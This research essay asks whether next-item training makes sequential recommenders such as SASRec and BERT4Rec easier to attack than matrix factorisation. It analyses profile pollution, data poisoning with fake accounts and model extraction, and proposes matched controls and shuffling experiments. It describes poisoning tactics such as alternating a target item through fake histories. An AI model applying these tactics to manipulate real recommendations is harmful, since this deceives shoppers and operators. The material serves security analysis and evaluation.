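# Does next-item training make sequential recommenders attackable in ways static recommenders are not?

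## How static and sequential recommenders are trained, and how they can be attacked

A recommender system ranks items, such as films, songs or products, for each user based on records of what people have bought, watched or clicked. Those records are easy to fake, because anyone can open an account on a shopping site and click on things. Sellers have a reason to fake them, because a product that appears in more people's recommendations will probably sell more.

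A static recommender learns from an unordered record of which users interacted with which items. A sequential recommender takes a user's ordered history as input and ranks items for the next step. *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction* (Yue, He and colleagues, 2021) argues that the way sequential recommenders are trained gives them weaknesses that static recommenders lack. Whether this is right depends on what each kind of model learns from a history.

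Suppose a customer of an outdoor shop with 1,000 products buys a tent, boots, a stove, a gas canister and a lantern, in that order. A static recommender represents the purchases as one row of a user-item matrix, a table with a row for each user and a column for each product. Five columns in that row hold a 1 and the other 995 are empty. The row would be the same if the customer had bought the items in any other order, so it doesn't record transitions, the directed steps from one item to the next, such as from the stove to the gas. A sequential recommender keeps the ordered list. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *BERT4Rec*, gave the example of a games console: people buy extra controllers soon after buying the console, and have little reason to buy them at other times.

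### Static recommenders

Matrix factorisation is the standard static method. It gives every user and every item a short vector of numbers, and the score of an item for a user is the inner product of their vectors:

score(u, i) = w_u · h_i

For example, if each vector has two numbers, a customer at (0.9, 0.1) and a stove at (0.8, 0.3) have a score of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. A cookery book at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.18 for the same customer, so the stove ranks higher. Training adjusts the vectors until the scores fit the matrix.

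It is less obvious what "fit" should mean. The simplest choice is to aim for a score of 1 wherever the customer bought the item and 0 everywhere else. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, pointed out the trouble with this: every item that the system ought to recommend later sits among the zeros, and a model flexible enough to fit the data exactly would score them all at 0 and could not rank them. Their alternative, Bayesian personalised ranking or BPR, is a pairwise ranking loss. It works on triples of a user u, an item i that the user has interacted with, and an item j that the user has not. The loss for one triple is

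−ln σ(score(u, i) − score(u, j))

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A further term penalises large parameters. Each training step draws a triple at random and shifts the vectors so that item i gains on item j, by more when the model has the pair the wrong way round. The camping customer supplies 5 × 995 = 4,975 such triples. None of them compares the tent with the stove, because the customer bought both and BPR infers no preference between two items that a user has already chosen. The order of purchase never enters.

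In plain matrix factorisation, the user's vector is a trained parameter. If the user buys another item, the recommendations stay the same until the system updates that vector. It can retrain everything, or it can use fold-in, which computes a vector for a new or changed user from their history while keeping the item vectors fixed. Rendle and colleagues noted that fold-in also works for BPR. A cruder version averages the vectors of the items in the history. *Neural Attentive Session-based Recommendation* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2017) used this version to apply matrix factorisation to anonymous shopping sessions. The model had the right next item among its top 20 in 31% of cases on one slice of a public click dataset and in 3% on a larger slice, while a simple method based on which items people click together reached about 52% on both. So a static baseline, including one in an attack experiment,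 can look weak because of how somebody adapted it to the task.

Other static models store no user vector. An item-similarity model represents the user by the items in their history. *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation* (Kang and McAuley, 2018) describes one such model, FISM, which scores a candidate by the inner product of its vector with the average of the vectors of the user's past items. An autoencoder takes the user's whole row of the matrix as input, passes it through a neural network, usually with a narrow middle layer, and outputs a reconstructed row. It recommends items whose columns were empty in the input but have high values in the output. Both are order-blind history models, which take a set of past items at run time. A new item therefore changes the ranking immediately, but its place in the sequence makes no difference.

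Some methods fall between static and sequential. Li and colleagues describe item-to-item methods that learn which items occur together in a session, regardless of order, but use only the last click to make recommendations.

### The next-item objective

A next-item objective is a training loss that rewards a high score for the item that actually came next. Li and colleagues set out how a history turns into training examples for it. The five purchases yield four:

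- tent → boots
- tent, boots → stove
- tent, boots, stove → gas canister
- tent, boots, stove, gas canister → lantern

In general, a history of n items yields n − 1 examples, each a prefix with the next item as its label. The model converts its scores into probabilities over the catalogue, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the label.

Kang and McAuley do the same work in one pass. The input is the history without its last item, and the expected output is the history shifted by one place, so the model should predict "boots" at the tent's position, "stove" at the boots' position, and so on. They block every connection from a position to later ones to keep the model from using later items. At each position, training on their loss raises the score of the true next item and lowers the score of one randomly drawn item from outside the user's history. Autoregressive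 training means training a model in this way, to predict the next item at every position from only the items before it.

Static and sequential recommenders can both be trained with the BPR formula. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation*, use it for sequential models by replacing the stored user vector with the output of a network that takes the sequence as input. The training samples still differ. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation*, describe a sample as a user-item pair in ordinary collaborative filtering and as a prefix plus its next item in a session-based model. A false history therefore enters the two kinds of training as different samples, even when the loss formula is the same.

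### Five sequential models

FPMC (factorised personalised Markov chains), introduced in 2010, combines a static model with a sequential one. It scores a candidate item by adding a second inner product, between the user's most recent item and the candidate, to the matrix-factorisation score. It therefore learns both the user's lasting tastes and the likely transitions between items.

Hidasi, Karatzoglou and colleagues introduced GRU4Rec in *Session-based Recommendations with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015). It processes clicks one at a time with a recurrent neural network, which carries a running summary from each step to the next, and uses that summary to rank candidates for the next item. *Evaluation of Session-based Recommendation Algorithms* (2018) lists a generalised BPR among GRU4Rec's losses. Li and colleagues kept the recurrent network in their model, NARM, and added attention, a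 learned weighting that lets some clicks in the session count more than others. They wanted to reduce the damage from accidental clicks.

SASRec, Kang and McAuley's model, replaces the recurrent network with self-attention, the mechanism behind the Transformer networks used for language. It adds a vector for each position so that it can tell the first item from the fifth. SASRec is closely related to static recommenders, which is relevant to the question of attacks. Kang and McAuley show that if SASRec uses a single attention layer, weights all past items equally, and loses its position vectors and a few other parts, it becomes FISM, a static model that ignores order. If they switch off the attention instead, it becomes a model of transitions from the last item alone.

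BERT4Rec, from Sun and colleagues, also uses self-attention, but each position can draw on items to its left and right. This would make ordinary next-item training trivial, because the answer would be visible in the input. Sun and colleagues instead used masked-item training, which hides some items and trains the model to fill them in from both sides. Given the camping history as tent, blank, stove, blank, lantern, the model might have to predict the boots and the gas canister, and it could use the lantern, a later purchase, as evidence for the gas canister. BERT4Rec is therefore not autoregressive, but it still predicts the next item at run time, when the system adds a blank to the end of the history for the model to fill in. Sun and colleagues also train it on some examples in which only the last item is hidden.

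*A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation* (2022) found that published results disagree about whether SASRec or BERT4Rec is more accurate, and that BERT4Rec reaches its best accuracy only when trained for long enough. If an attack affects one model more than the other, the difference may be due to the amount of training, the training objective, or both.

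### Three kinds of attack

Most attacks in this literature aim to promote a target item, which the attacker wants the system to recommend. They differ in what the attacker can see and change, and in whether the system must retrain before the attack takes effect.

In profile pollution, the attacker alters a real user's history to change that user's recommendations. Yue and colleagues assume an attacker who can read the history and append items to it, for example through malware on the user's device. The attack requires no retraining because it changes only the input to the trained model. It affects only users whose histories the attacker can access. In plain matrix factorisation, however, the new items have no effect until the system updates the stored user vector.

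In a data poisoning attack, the attacker registers fake accounts, gives each a false history, and waits for the operator to retrain the model on them, which can bias recommendations for every user. Papers differ on what the attacker can see. Zhang and colleagues assume the attacker can see every user's full activity history but not the model's design or parameters, and gets only limited feedback on how often the target appears. Zhao and colleagues call access to all histories impractical. Their attacker sees only the histories that some users publish, such as reviews on shopping sites, and can query the model. They use about 1% as many fake accounts as real users.

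In model extraction, an attacker sends histories to the recommender, records the ranked lists it returns, and trains a surrogate model to reproduce them. Extraction does not change the recommender or require it to be retrained, and it does not by itself promote any item. But the attacker can inspect the surrogate freely and use it to plan pollution or poisoning, hoping the attack will also work on the original. Yue and colleagues study an attacker who has no training data, can send only a limited number of queries, and sees only the top 100 items for each. The attacker knows the model's general design in some of their experiments but not in others.

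### Hit rate and NDCG@10

These experiments repeatedly use two measures. The hit rate at ten is the share of test cases in which the item of interest appears in the top ten recommendations. NDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also depends on the item's rank within the ten. With a single item of interest at rank r, a case scores 1/log₂(r + 1) if r is at most ten, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the item ranks first, third and twelfth for three different users. The hit rate is 2/3. The NDCG@10 scores are 1, 0.5 and 0, which average 0.5.

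A paper can report accuracy and attack success under the same metric name, but the item of interest differs. For accuracy, it is the item the user actually chose next, which researchers held back from training. For an attack, it is the target item, and a high value means the attack succeeded.

Scores also depend on how many items the true item is ranked against. To save computing time, Kang and McAuley rank it against only 100 others, drawn at random, and Yue and colleagues do the same. A random ranking would then put the true item in the top ten about one time in ten. In the full catalogue of the Amazon Beauty dataset, which has 54,542 items in the version that Sun and colleagues use, it would do so about once in 5,000. How the 100 items are drawn also has a large effect. On the film-rating dataset MovieLens-1M, a baseline that recommends the most popular items has a hit rate of 0.43 in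 Kang and McAuley's results and 0.14 in those of Sun and colleagues, who draw popular items more often. Attack scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and a high NDCG@10 for a target item among 101 candidates doesn't necessarily mean that many real users would see it.

### The 2021 claim

Yue and colleagues wrote that sequential recommenders have "unique vulnerabilities due to the specific autoregressive regimes used to train them". They reasoned that an attacker can use a model that predicts the next item to generate realistic histories one item at a time. They attacked NARM, SASRec and BERT4Rec, but their overview labels BERT4Rec's training "auto-encoding", so it lacks the autoregressive training they blame for the vulnerabilities. They did not attack a static recommender, and they left the extraction of matrix-factorisation models to future work.

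Whether a vulnerability is unique to sequential recommenders depends on which static model they are compared with and in what respect. SASRec differs from plain matrix factorisation in at least four ways: its use of order, its reading of a history at run time, its next-item objective, and the size and flexibility of its network. If SASRec proves easier to attack, any of the four could be responsible. Separating them requires a matched control, which means running the same attack with the same data and budget on a model that differs only in the property under test.

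Some of the models above come close to that. An item-similarity model or an autoencoder reads a history at run time without using its order, so either would be a better comparison for SASRec than matrix factorisation in a test of profile pollution. Comparing FPMC with and without its transition term would show what transitions add. Kang and McAuley also trained a SASRec without position embeddings, which keeps the next-item objective but loses most of the information about order. Its NDCG@10 was slightly higher than the full model's on Amazon Beauty (0.318 against 0.314) and slightly lower on MovieLens-1M (0.577 against 0.591). The most recent item still has its own direct route to the output, so their description of it as a model for which order does not matter is a little too strong. It would still be a far closer control than those usually used in attack papers.

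## The same fake accounts under matrix factorisation and under next-item training

Suppose 100 customers of a shop looked at item A, and 60 of them went on to item B and 40 to item C. An attacker wants to promote item T, which none of these customers has seen. The attacker registers ten fake accounts that each look at A and then T. The effect depends on what the recommender counts.

*Evaluation of Session-based Recommendation Algorithms* describes two counting methods that differ mainly in their use of order. A first-order Markov chain counts how often each item came immediately after A and divides by the number of times any item did. The fake accounts raise that total from 100 to 110, so the probability of T after A rises from zero to 10/110 (about 9.1%). B drops from 60% to 54.5% and C from 40% to 36.4%. Simple association rules count how often each item appeared in the same session as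 A, in any order. If every session contains just two items, they also give T a score of 10/110.

If the fake accounts look at T first and A second, the association rules give the same score as before, because A and T still occur together ten times. The Markov chain gives T a probability of zero after A, and B and C return to 60% and 40%. It has learned to recommend A to people looking at T, which is useless to the attacker.

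In this example, the order-sensitive method is no easier to attack. It gives T at most the same 9.1%, and nothing if the attacker gets the order wrong. Longer histories complicate this. If each of the 100 real customers looked at nine more items after A, they would produce 900 co-occurrences with A but only 100 transitions from A. At most nine items can have more than ten of those transitions, so ten fake accounts guarantee T a place in the top ten after A, ties aside. But up to 81 items could have more than ten of the 900 co-occurrences, and T might rank below all of them. However, a single unordered history can link T to many items. A fake account with T and nine other items adds nine co-occurrences with T, but at most one transition into T if T appears only once.

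### Reordering a history

Most modern recommenders adjust vectors and network weights to reduce a loss, and do not store counts. The role of order is still visible in the loss. For matrix factorisation, the full BPR loss is

L_BPR = Σ₍u,i,j₎ −ln σ(w_u · h_i − w_u · h_j) + λ‖Θ‖²

This sums the losses for single triples and adds the penalty on large parameters, where Θ is all the user and item vectors and λ is the weight of the penalty. BPR dates from 2009, but *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition* (2025) still calls it the standard objective for data such as clicks and purchases. Rendle and colleagues build the triples from an unordered set of user-item pairs, so reversing the order of a customer's purchases leaves the triples unchanged.

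Fold-in ignores order too. Rendle, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Performance of iALS on Item Recommendation Benchmarks*, study iALS, a form of matrix factorisation with a squared loss. It pulls the scores of observed user-item pairs towards 1 and, with a smaller weight α, pulls all scores towards 0. Once the item vectors are fixed, setting the derivative of this loss to zero gives the best vector for a user with item set S:

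w = (Σ_{i in S} h_i h_iᵀ + α Σ_{all i} h_i h_iᵀ + λI)⁻¹ Σ_{i in S} h_i

Here I is the identity matrix. The user's history enters only through two sums over S, so its order makes no difference. If each vector is a single number, the matrix inverse becomes division. For example, a user might have two items whose vectors are 0.8 and 0.5. If the squares of all the item vectors in the catalogue add up to 10, with α = 0.1 and λ = 0.11, the user's vector is (0.8 + 0.5) / (0.64 + 0.25 + 1 + 0.11) = 0.65, whichever item came first. *ImplicitSLIM and How it Improves Embedding-based Collaborative Filtering* (2024) uses the same kind of closed-form step to compute vectors for users who were absent from training.

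The next-item cross-entropy for a history x₁, …, x_n is

L_next = −Σ_{t=1}^{n−1} ln [ exp s(x_{t+1} | x₁, …, x_t) / Σ_j exp s(j | x₁, …, x_t) ]

where s is the model's score for a candidate given the items so far, and j runs over the catalogue. For a customer who bought a tent, boots and a stove, in that order, the loss is

−ln p(boots | tent) − ln p(stove | tent, boots)

and for the reversed history it is

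−ln p(boots | stove) − ln p(tent | stove, boots)

Both terms have changed. The stove is a label in one case and never a label in the other.

This loss also explains the 9.1%. For a model that uses only the last item and can assign any probabilities to the next item, the 110 transitions from A contribute −60 ln p(B) − 40 ln p(C) − 10 ln p(T) to the loss. That sum is smallest when the probabilities equal the observed fractions, 54.5%, 36.4% and 9.1%. A real network shares parameters between contexts, so it will not match these fractions exactly.

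Some of the sensitivity to order comes from how training splits each history into past items and a next item to predict, and would remain even if the network could not read order. A model might average the vectors of a user's past items and keep separate vectors for candidate items. At run time, it cannot distinguish the history "A, T" from "T, A". But if it trains with the next-item loss on "A then T", it learns to score T highly for people who have seen A, whereas training on "T then A" makes it score A highly for people who have seen T.

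Masked-item training falls between matrix factorisation and next-item training in its sensitivity to order. When BERT4Rec trains on "T then A" with T hidden, it learns to predict T from an A on its right. At run time the hidden item is at the end, so A is on its left. The more the trained model distinguishes these two positions, the less of the false association carries over. Reversing the fake histories might therefore weaken the attack on BERT4Rec without cancelling it.

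Experimental details can blur the contrast. Yue and colleagues hold out the last two items of each user's history for validation and testing, a common practice. If researchers did the same to fake histories, order would determine which items a static model trained on. Sequential models also drop older items. Kang and McAuley keep only the 200 most recent items per user on MovieLens-1M and the 50 most recent on their other datasets, so earlier items in a long fake history have no effect on SASRec.

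### Repeating the target item

In an ordered history, the same item can also count more than once. Yue and colleagues build fake histories that start with the target item and alternate it with other items. They choose items that are unlikely to appear alongside the target, so that the retrained model learns to predict the target even after seemingly irrelevant items.

In a 50-item history of this kind, T appears 25 times. It is the next-item label in 24 of the 49 training examples, or nearly half, because nothing comes before its first appearance. In a binary user-item matrix, the same history fills 26 cells, one for T and one for each of the 25 other items. Under BPR, T is the positive item in one triple in 26, or less than 4%.

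On Amazon Beauty, Yue and colleagues add 402 fake accounts and allow histories of up to 50 items. They spread these accounts over a group of targets, but if all 402 promoted one item, that item would be a label 402 × 24 = 9,648 times in next-item training, while filling 402 cells of the binary matrix in matrix factorisation. The average item in that dataset has about seven real interactions.

Some forms of matrix factorisation keep the repeats, so it doesn't follow that next-item training is 24 times as easy to poison. *Fast Matrix Factorization for Online Recommendation with Implicit Feedback* (2017) describes a loss that gives each cell of the matrix a confidence weight, which an operator can let grow with the number of interactions. The cell for T would then count for more than the cells beside it. But a larger weight only pulls the score harder towards 1, whereas each extra label in next-item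 training comes with a different context.

Many data pipelines also keep only one interaction per user and item before training. If the pipeline keeps the earliest, the alternating history becomes T followed by 25 other items, and T is never a label. If it keeps the latest, T ends up second from last and is a label once.

A subtler problem with the count of 24 is that all 24 prefixes already contain T. A Markov chain uses only the last item, so it learns that 24 different items lead to T. SASRec uses the whole prefix, so it might learn only that T comes back once a person has seen it. That would do little to promote T to real users who haven't seen it. We can't tell from the number of labels which of these a trained network learns.

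The comparison also depends on how one measures the attacker's budget. Twenty-five fake accounts that each look at A and T use 50 interactions, the same number as one alternating history, and they fill 25 cells for T. Repetition favours the attack on the sequential model if both attacks are allowed the same number of accounts, but most of that advantage may disappear if they are allowed the same number of interactions and any number of accounts.

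### How false histories reach real users

In matrix factorisation, each fake account has its own vector, which the system never uses to make recommendations to anyone else. A real user's score for T is w_u · h_T, so a fake account can change it only through the item vectors. It can move T's vector directly, or move the vectors of other items, which then shift the real user's vector during training.

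The BPR update shows how this works. When training draws a triple with fake user f, target T and some other item j, it adds a multiple of w_f to T's vector:

h_T ← h_T + ηe w_f

The learning rate η sets the step size, and e is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly. Leaving aside the penalty on large vectors, a real user's score for T rises by ηe(w_u · w_f). Suppose the fake user's vector is (0.9, 0.1) and ηe is 0.05. The score rises by 0.037 for a real user at (0.8, 0.2) and by 0.009 for one at (0.1, 0.9). The fake account mostly affects people whose tastes match the other items in its history, because those items shape its vector.

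This route can be quite effective if T is obscure. iALS computes an item's vector from the vectors of the users who have interacted with it, using the fold-in formula with users and items swapped. If T has three real buyers and ten fake ones, the fake accounts supply ten of the thirteen vectors in the sum that sets its direction.

SASRec has no separate vector for the fake account. Huang (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation Beyond the LLM Paradigm*, points out that the model doesn't use the user's identity, so two users with the same sequence of items get the same scores. Training on "A then T" therefore changes how the model ranks items for every real user whose history is just A and, because the network's weights are shared, for users with similar histories.

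A fake account can copy a real customer's history and then add T. SASRec then trains on an example whose input is exactly that customer's current history and whose label is T. The customer's own data contain no competing label for that input, because the customer has not yet made a next choice. In matrix factorisation, the fake account has its own vector, so the false signal can reach the customer only through the item vectors.

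This suggests that each fake account should have more effect under next-item training, but the argument needs testing. It is weaker if a private vector does little to isolate a fake account from real users, which may be the case. In the basic form of iALS, the item vectors and each user's set of items determine the final user vectors, so a duplicate account with the same items as a real customer ends up with the same vector.

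Shared weights can also hinder the attacker. The 100 real transitions from A train the same function as the ten false ones, and in the counting example they limit T's share of transitions from A to 9.1%. In matrix factorisation, very few real interactions constrain an obscure item's vector.

A sequence encoder probably does let an attacker target more precisely, since it can raise T after A without raising it much elsewhere. Matrix factorisation raises T for every user whose vector points in roughly the same direction as the fake user's. But this difference depends on the size of the model. The iALS models in the 2021 study use up to 8,192 numbers per vector, which makes it easier to raise T for only a narrow group than with the 50 or fewer that Kang and McAuley allow their BPR baseline.

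Zhang and colleagues reported a larger gain from their poisoning attack against FPMC than against matrix factorisation. Like matrix factorisation, FPMC has a private vector for every user, so the lack of one cannot explain that result.

### Four properties and their matched controls

SASRec has four properties that could help an attacker and that plain matrix factorisation lacks. It is sensitive to order, so an attacker can plant a transition. It takes a history as input at run time, so profile pollution works without retraining. It has no private user vectors, which may help data poisoning. Its outputs can also be fed back as inputs, and Yue and colleagues use this to generate histories for model extraction.

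History-based models that ignore order have all of these except sensitivity to order. Like SASRec, they take a user's history as input at run time and store no user vectors.

Their outputs can also serve as inputs. Item-based nearest neighbours, which Rendle and colleagues also train with BPR, scores a candidate by adding up its similarities to the items in the user's history. Suppose the tent has a similarity of 0.6 to the stove, 0.5 to the boots and 0.2 to the gas canister, and the stove has a similarity of 0.9 to the gas canister and 0.1 to the boots. If the history contains only the tent, the model ranks the stove first. Once the stove joins the history, the gas canister scores 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 and the boots score 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so the model recommends the gas canister next.

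In this way, a static model produces a plausible history of tent, stove and gas canister. It generates the items in sequence, but would give the same next ranking for any ordering of the three. The history contains information about which items go together, but none about transitions. An attacker can therefore feed recommendations back into any model that takes items as input and displays items as output, whether or not its training was autoregressive. Autoregressive training might still make the generated histories more realistic, or more useful for copying the model.

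| Property | Plain matrix factorisation | Item-similarity model or autoencoder | SASRec | Matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive to order | No | No | Yes | Same network trained on shuffled histories |
| Takes a history as run-time input | No | Yes | Yes | Matrix factorisation with and without fold-in |
| Works without private user vectors | No | Yes | Yes | SASRec with and without user vectors |
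| Outputs can be fed back as inputs | No | Yes | Yes | Same feedback procedure on an order-blind history model |

Shuffling the histories before training keeps SASRec from learning that T comes after A rather than before it. Removing the position vectors isn't enough, because the model still trains on prefixes with next-item labels.

Shuffling only the fake histories tests whether the attack depends on the order of its own items. To test whether a model that learns order is easier to attack than one that cannot, researchers have to shuffle the real histories as well. In the A-to-T example, shuffling only the fake accounts leaves about five that go from A to T, and the probability of T after A falls to 5/105, or 4.8%. Shuffling everyone's history also halves the real transitions from A, to about 30 for B and 20 for C, which brings the probability of T back to 5/55, or 9.1%.

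Fold-in isolates the effect of run-time input unusually well. Researchers can train one iALS model, add items to a user's history, and compare the recommendations before and after recomputing the user's vector. The item vectors and training data stay the same.

A variant of SASRec described by Kang and McAuley could test the role of private vectors. They added a trained vector for each user to the network's output before scoring the items, and found that it did not improve accuracy. If private vectors absorb part of a false signal, the same fake accounts should promote T less in this variant than in the standard model. No difference would be harder to interpret, because the variant keeps the shared encoder. A second test, which does not involve order, would compare matrix factorisation with an item-similarity model, both trained with BPR and using vectors of the same length.

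For feedback, researchers would run the same procedure on SASRec and on an order-blind history model, with the same number of queries, and compare each with random histories. That would show whether sequential models differ from order-blind ones in this respect, but not whether autoregressive training causes the difference. To test that, they would need to train two otherwise identical networks, one with a next-item objective and one with a masked-item objective. Comparing SASRec with BERT4Rec would not isolate the effect of the objective, because the two models also differ in which positions their attention can use.

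The controls also have to be well trained. On the Million Song Dataset, an earlier study reported that iALS had a recall (the share of a user's held-out songs that appear in the top 20) of 0.211. With better settings, Rendle and colleagues raised it to 0.309, above every other method in their comparison except EASE, a linear item-similarity model. An attack might affect a badly tuned iALS less than SASRec simply because iALS had learned less from all of its data, including the fake accounts.

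## Shuffling histories to see whether the models use order

If a trained recommender gives the same recommendations whatever order a history is in, an attacker gains nothing by arranging false items in a particular order. Several groups have tested how much sequential recommenders depend on order by shuffling histories and measuring what changes.

Shuffling a history can disturb both its transitions and its recency, the information about which item is newest. The camping customer bought a lantern last. Shuffling only the four earlier purchases changes most of the transitions but leaves the lantern as the newest item. If the lantern moves too, the recency is also lost. Neither shuffle affects co-occurrence, the fact that one customer bought all five items.

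A model that relied on co-occurrence alone would give the same output after either shuffle. A model that gave extra weight to the newest item would change its output only when the lantern moved. If the output changes while the lantern stays last, the model must have learned something about the order of the earlier purchases.

### Fifteen datasets with shuffled inputs

*Does It Look Sequential?* (Klenitskiy, Volodkevich et al., 2024) tests 12 datasets common in papers on sequential recommendation and three newer ones from industry. One of its tests, which needs no recommender, counts rules of the form "item X, then immediately item Y", and similar rules with two items before the last. A rule qualifies if the sequence occurs about five times or more and Y follows at least about 10% of the occurrences of X. For example, if a dataset contains 200 stove purchases and a gas canister comes straight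 after 30 of them, the rule has a confidence of 15% and qualifies. The test then shuffles every user's history and counts again. Rules that still qualify after shuffling are ones that chance would produce anyway, for instance because both items are very popular.

For the other two tests, Klenitskiy and colleagues trained SASRec and GRU4Rec on histories in their real order, then gave each trained model a user's real history and a shuffled copy. One test measures how much accuracy the model loses in predicting the user's actual next item. The other measures how much the top-ten list changes, using the Jaccard score, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of different items across both. Two top-ten lists with five items in common score 5/15, or one third. They treat a higher Jaccard score, or an accuracy loss below 10%, as a sign of weak order.

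| Dataset | Content | Change in SASRec's NDCG@10 | Change in GRU4Rec's NDCG@10 | Jaccard score of SASRec's lists | Two-item rules, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30Music | Music | −92% | −96% | 0.12 | 273,654 → 464 |
| Zvuk | Music | −70% | −82% | 0.11 | 77,209 → 414 |
| MovieLens-20M | Films | −61% | −67% | 0.12 | 536 → 0 |
| MegaMarket | Shopping | −45% | −56% | 0.19 | 54,265 → 1,164 |
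| Amazon Beauty | Shopping | −43% | −26% | 0.24 | 443 → 12 |
| Amazon Games | Shopping | −38% | −17% | 0.22 | 207 → 17 |
| Amazon Sports | Shopping | −32% | −18% | 0.26 | 129 → 7 |
| OTTO | Shopping | −28% | −37% | 0.28 | 4,907 → 492 |
| Yoochoose | Shopping | −27% | −34% | 0.46 | 16,848 → 3,057 |
| Steam | Video games | −12% | −9% | 0.59 | 247 → 1 |
| Gowalla | Social network | −8% | −2% | 0.45 | 26,181 → 11,486 |
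| Diginetica | Shopping | −7% | −16% | 0.52 | 1,464 → 379 |
| Foursquare | Social network | −5% | 0% | 0.39 | 3,937 → 1,641 |
| RetailRocket | Shopping | −2% | −5% | 0.47 | 2,463 → 1,145 |
| Yelp | Social network | +5% | −7% | 0.37 | 30 → 2 |

Klenitskiy and colleagues conclude that Foursquare, Gowalla, RetailRocket, Steam and Yelp have weak sequential structure, and that Diginetica is borderline. The rule counts for Steam and Yelp suggest strong structure instead, because almost no rules survive shuffling. But Steam had only 247 rules before shuffling and Yelp had 30, in datasets with millions of interactions.

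The change in the lists may be more informative about attacks than the loss of accuracy. On Yelp, shuffling didn't reduce SASRec's NDCG@10 at all, yet the lists from the original and shuffled histories shared only five or six items out of ten (a score of 0.37). SASRec had learned to respond to the order of a Yelp history even though this didn't help it predict what people did next. A model can therefore respond to order even when order is weak in its dataset, and an attacker could exploit that response whether or not it makes the model more accurate.

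The largest effects in the table may partly reflect a larger-scale loss of recent items. Klenitskiy and colleagues limit the input to 128 items, and the average 30Music history has 517. If they shuffled each history before cutting it, older plays would replace about three-quarters of the 128 newest in a history of average length, and the model would lose most of the user's recent listening as well as its order.

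The results also depend on how researchers filter the data. The figures in the table come from datasets that exclude users and items with fewer than five interactions. When Klenitskiy and colleagues removed only users with fewer than two interactions, SASRec's loss from shuffling shrank from 38% to 6% on Amazon Games and from 32% to 10% on Amazon Sports.

### MovieLens and its own recommendations

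In *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens*, Fan, Ji and colleagues (2023) studied 4.2 million ratings made from 2015 to 2018 on MovieLens, a website where people rate films and receive recommendations. They shuffled the training histories, left the validation and test items unchanged, and retrained three sequential models. SASRec's hit rate at ten fell by 42%, from 0.103 to 0.060. The hit rate of TiSASRec, which adds the time between interactions to SASRec, fell by 48%, from 0.138 to 0.072. The hit rate of Caser, which uses a convolutional network to look for local patterns, fell by 52%, from 0.071 to 0.034.

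These losses show that the models had learned something from the order of the training data. In the usual code for this set-up, though, the model makes its test prediction from the user's training items followed by the validation item, so the shuffle probably scrambled the run-time histories too, except for their last item.

Fan and colleagues argue that much of this order comes from the MovieLens website. A new user first rates films from a limited pool of mostly well-known titles. After 15 ratings, the site draws on a much larger pool and uses the user's ratings to choose which films to list on the next page, by default picking films similar to those already rated. A model that accurately predicts which film a user rates next is therefore partly predicting what MovieLens's recommendation engine will display.

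The order of the ratings has little to do with the order in which people watched the films. Nearly half of the users entered all their ratings in a single day, and about 7.5% of ratings have the same timestamp as another by the same user. *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (Hidasi and Czapp, 2023) also describes the sequential patterns in another release, MovieLens10M, as artificial, and attributes them to tied timestamps combined with files that are already sorted. If a file lists tied ratings by film number, for example, film 12 comes before film 40 for every user who rated both at once, and a model can learn that order.

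An attacker can exploit artificial order as easily as real order if the model has learned it. But a successful attack on MovieLens may depend on patterns that a shop's data don't contain.

### How much depends on the last item

Later studies kept the last item in place to separate recency from the rest of the order. In *Markovian Pre-Trained Transformer for Next-Item Recommendation*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with GRU4Rec, SASRec and HSTU, a newer Transformer-style model that also uses the time of each interaction. Across seven datasets, they found that shuffling everything except the last item caused no statistically significant change in NDCG@10, but shuffling the last item as well generally lowered accuracy. They conclude that these models combine the latest item with a summary of the user's tastes that barely depends on order.

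Kozaki, Sakurai and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Dominance as a Structural Account of Last-Item Reliance*, found the same pattern for SASRec on sparse datasets, including Amazon Beauty. On MovieLens-1M, however, shuffling the earlier items caused a moderate loss, and moving the last item as well caused a much larger one. On Steam and Diginetica, neither shuffle affected any of the models much.

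Kozaki and colleagues trace this reliance on the last item partly to SASRec's residual connection. At each position, the attention layer gathers information from the items so far, and the residual connection then adds the position's own input back to the result. On Beauty, other positions contributed 78% of the result before this addition and 12% after it. On MovieLens-1M, they contributed 86% before and 40% after. SASRec makes its prediction from the final position, so the last item has the most influence. Weakening the residual connection in trained models reduced the last item's influence and lowered accuracy. This explanation doesn't carry over directly to BERT4Rec, which has a blank at the final position instead of a real item.

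Transitions may still matter to a model that is unaffected by shuffling everything before the last item. A first-order Markov chain, for example, learns only transitions and predicts from the last item alone. If SASRec behaves like a Markov chain on Beauty, a false transition from A to T could work very well on users whose last item is A. But a model could also rely on the last item by recommending whatever co-occurs with it, whether before or after it. Shuffling run-time histories can't distinguish these two possibilities.

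Petrov, Chandar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sequential Recommendation Benchmarks Really Require Higher-Order Sequence Modelling?*, give some evidence that directed transitions are enough to make good predictions. In this work in progress from Spotify, they built a model that counts which items tend to come later than which others, giving more weight to items that are close together. It scores a candidate a for a history h₁, …, h_m by

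score(a) = Σ_j w_j ln P(a | h_j) + λ ln pop(a)

where P(a | h_j) is the estimated probability that a follows item h_j, the weights w_j generally favour recent items, pop(a) is the candidate's popularity and λ controls how much popularity counts. Each past item contributes separately, so the model can't learn that the stove and the gas canister together suggest something that neither suggests alone.

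This model beat eSASRec, an improved version of SASRec, by 21% on Beauty and 4% on MovieLens-1M in NDCG@10. It was 27% worse on MovieLens-20M, so the Transformer probably learns something beyond pairs there. Even a model that used only the last item scored 0.053 on Beauty, about the same as SASRec's 0.054. If SASRec learns mainly pairs on Beauty, an attacker doesn't need to plant longer patterns.

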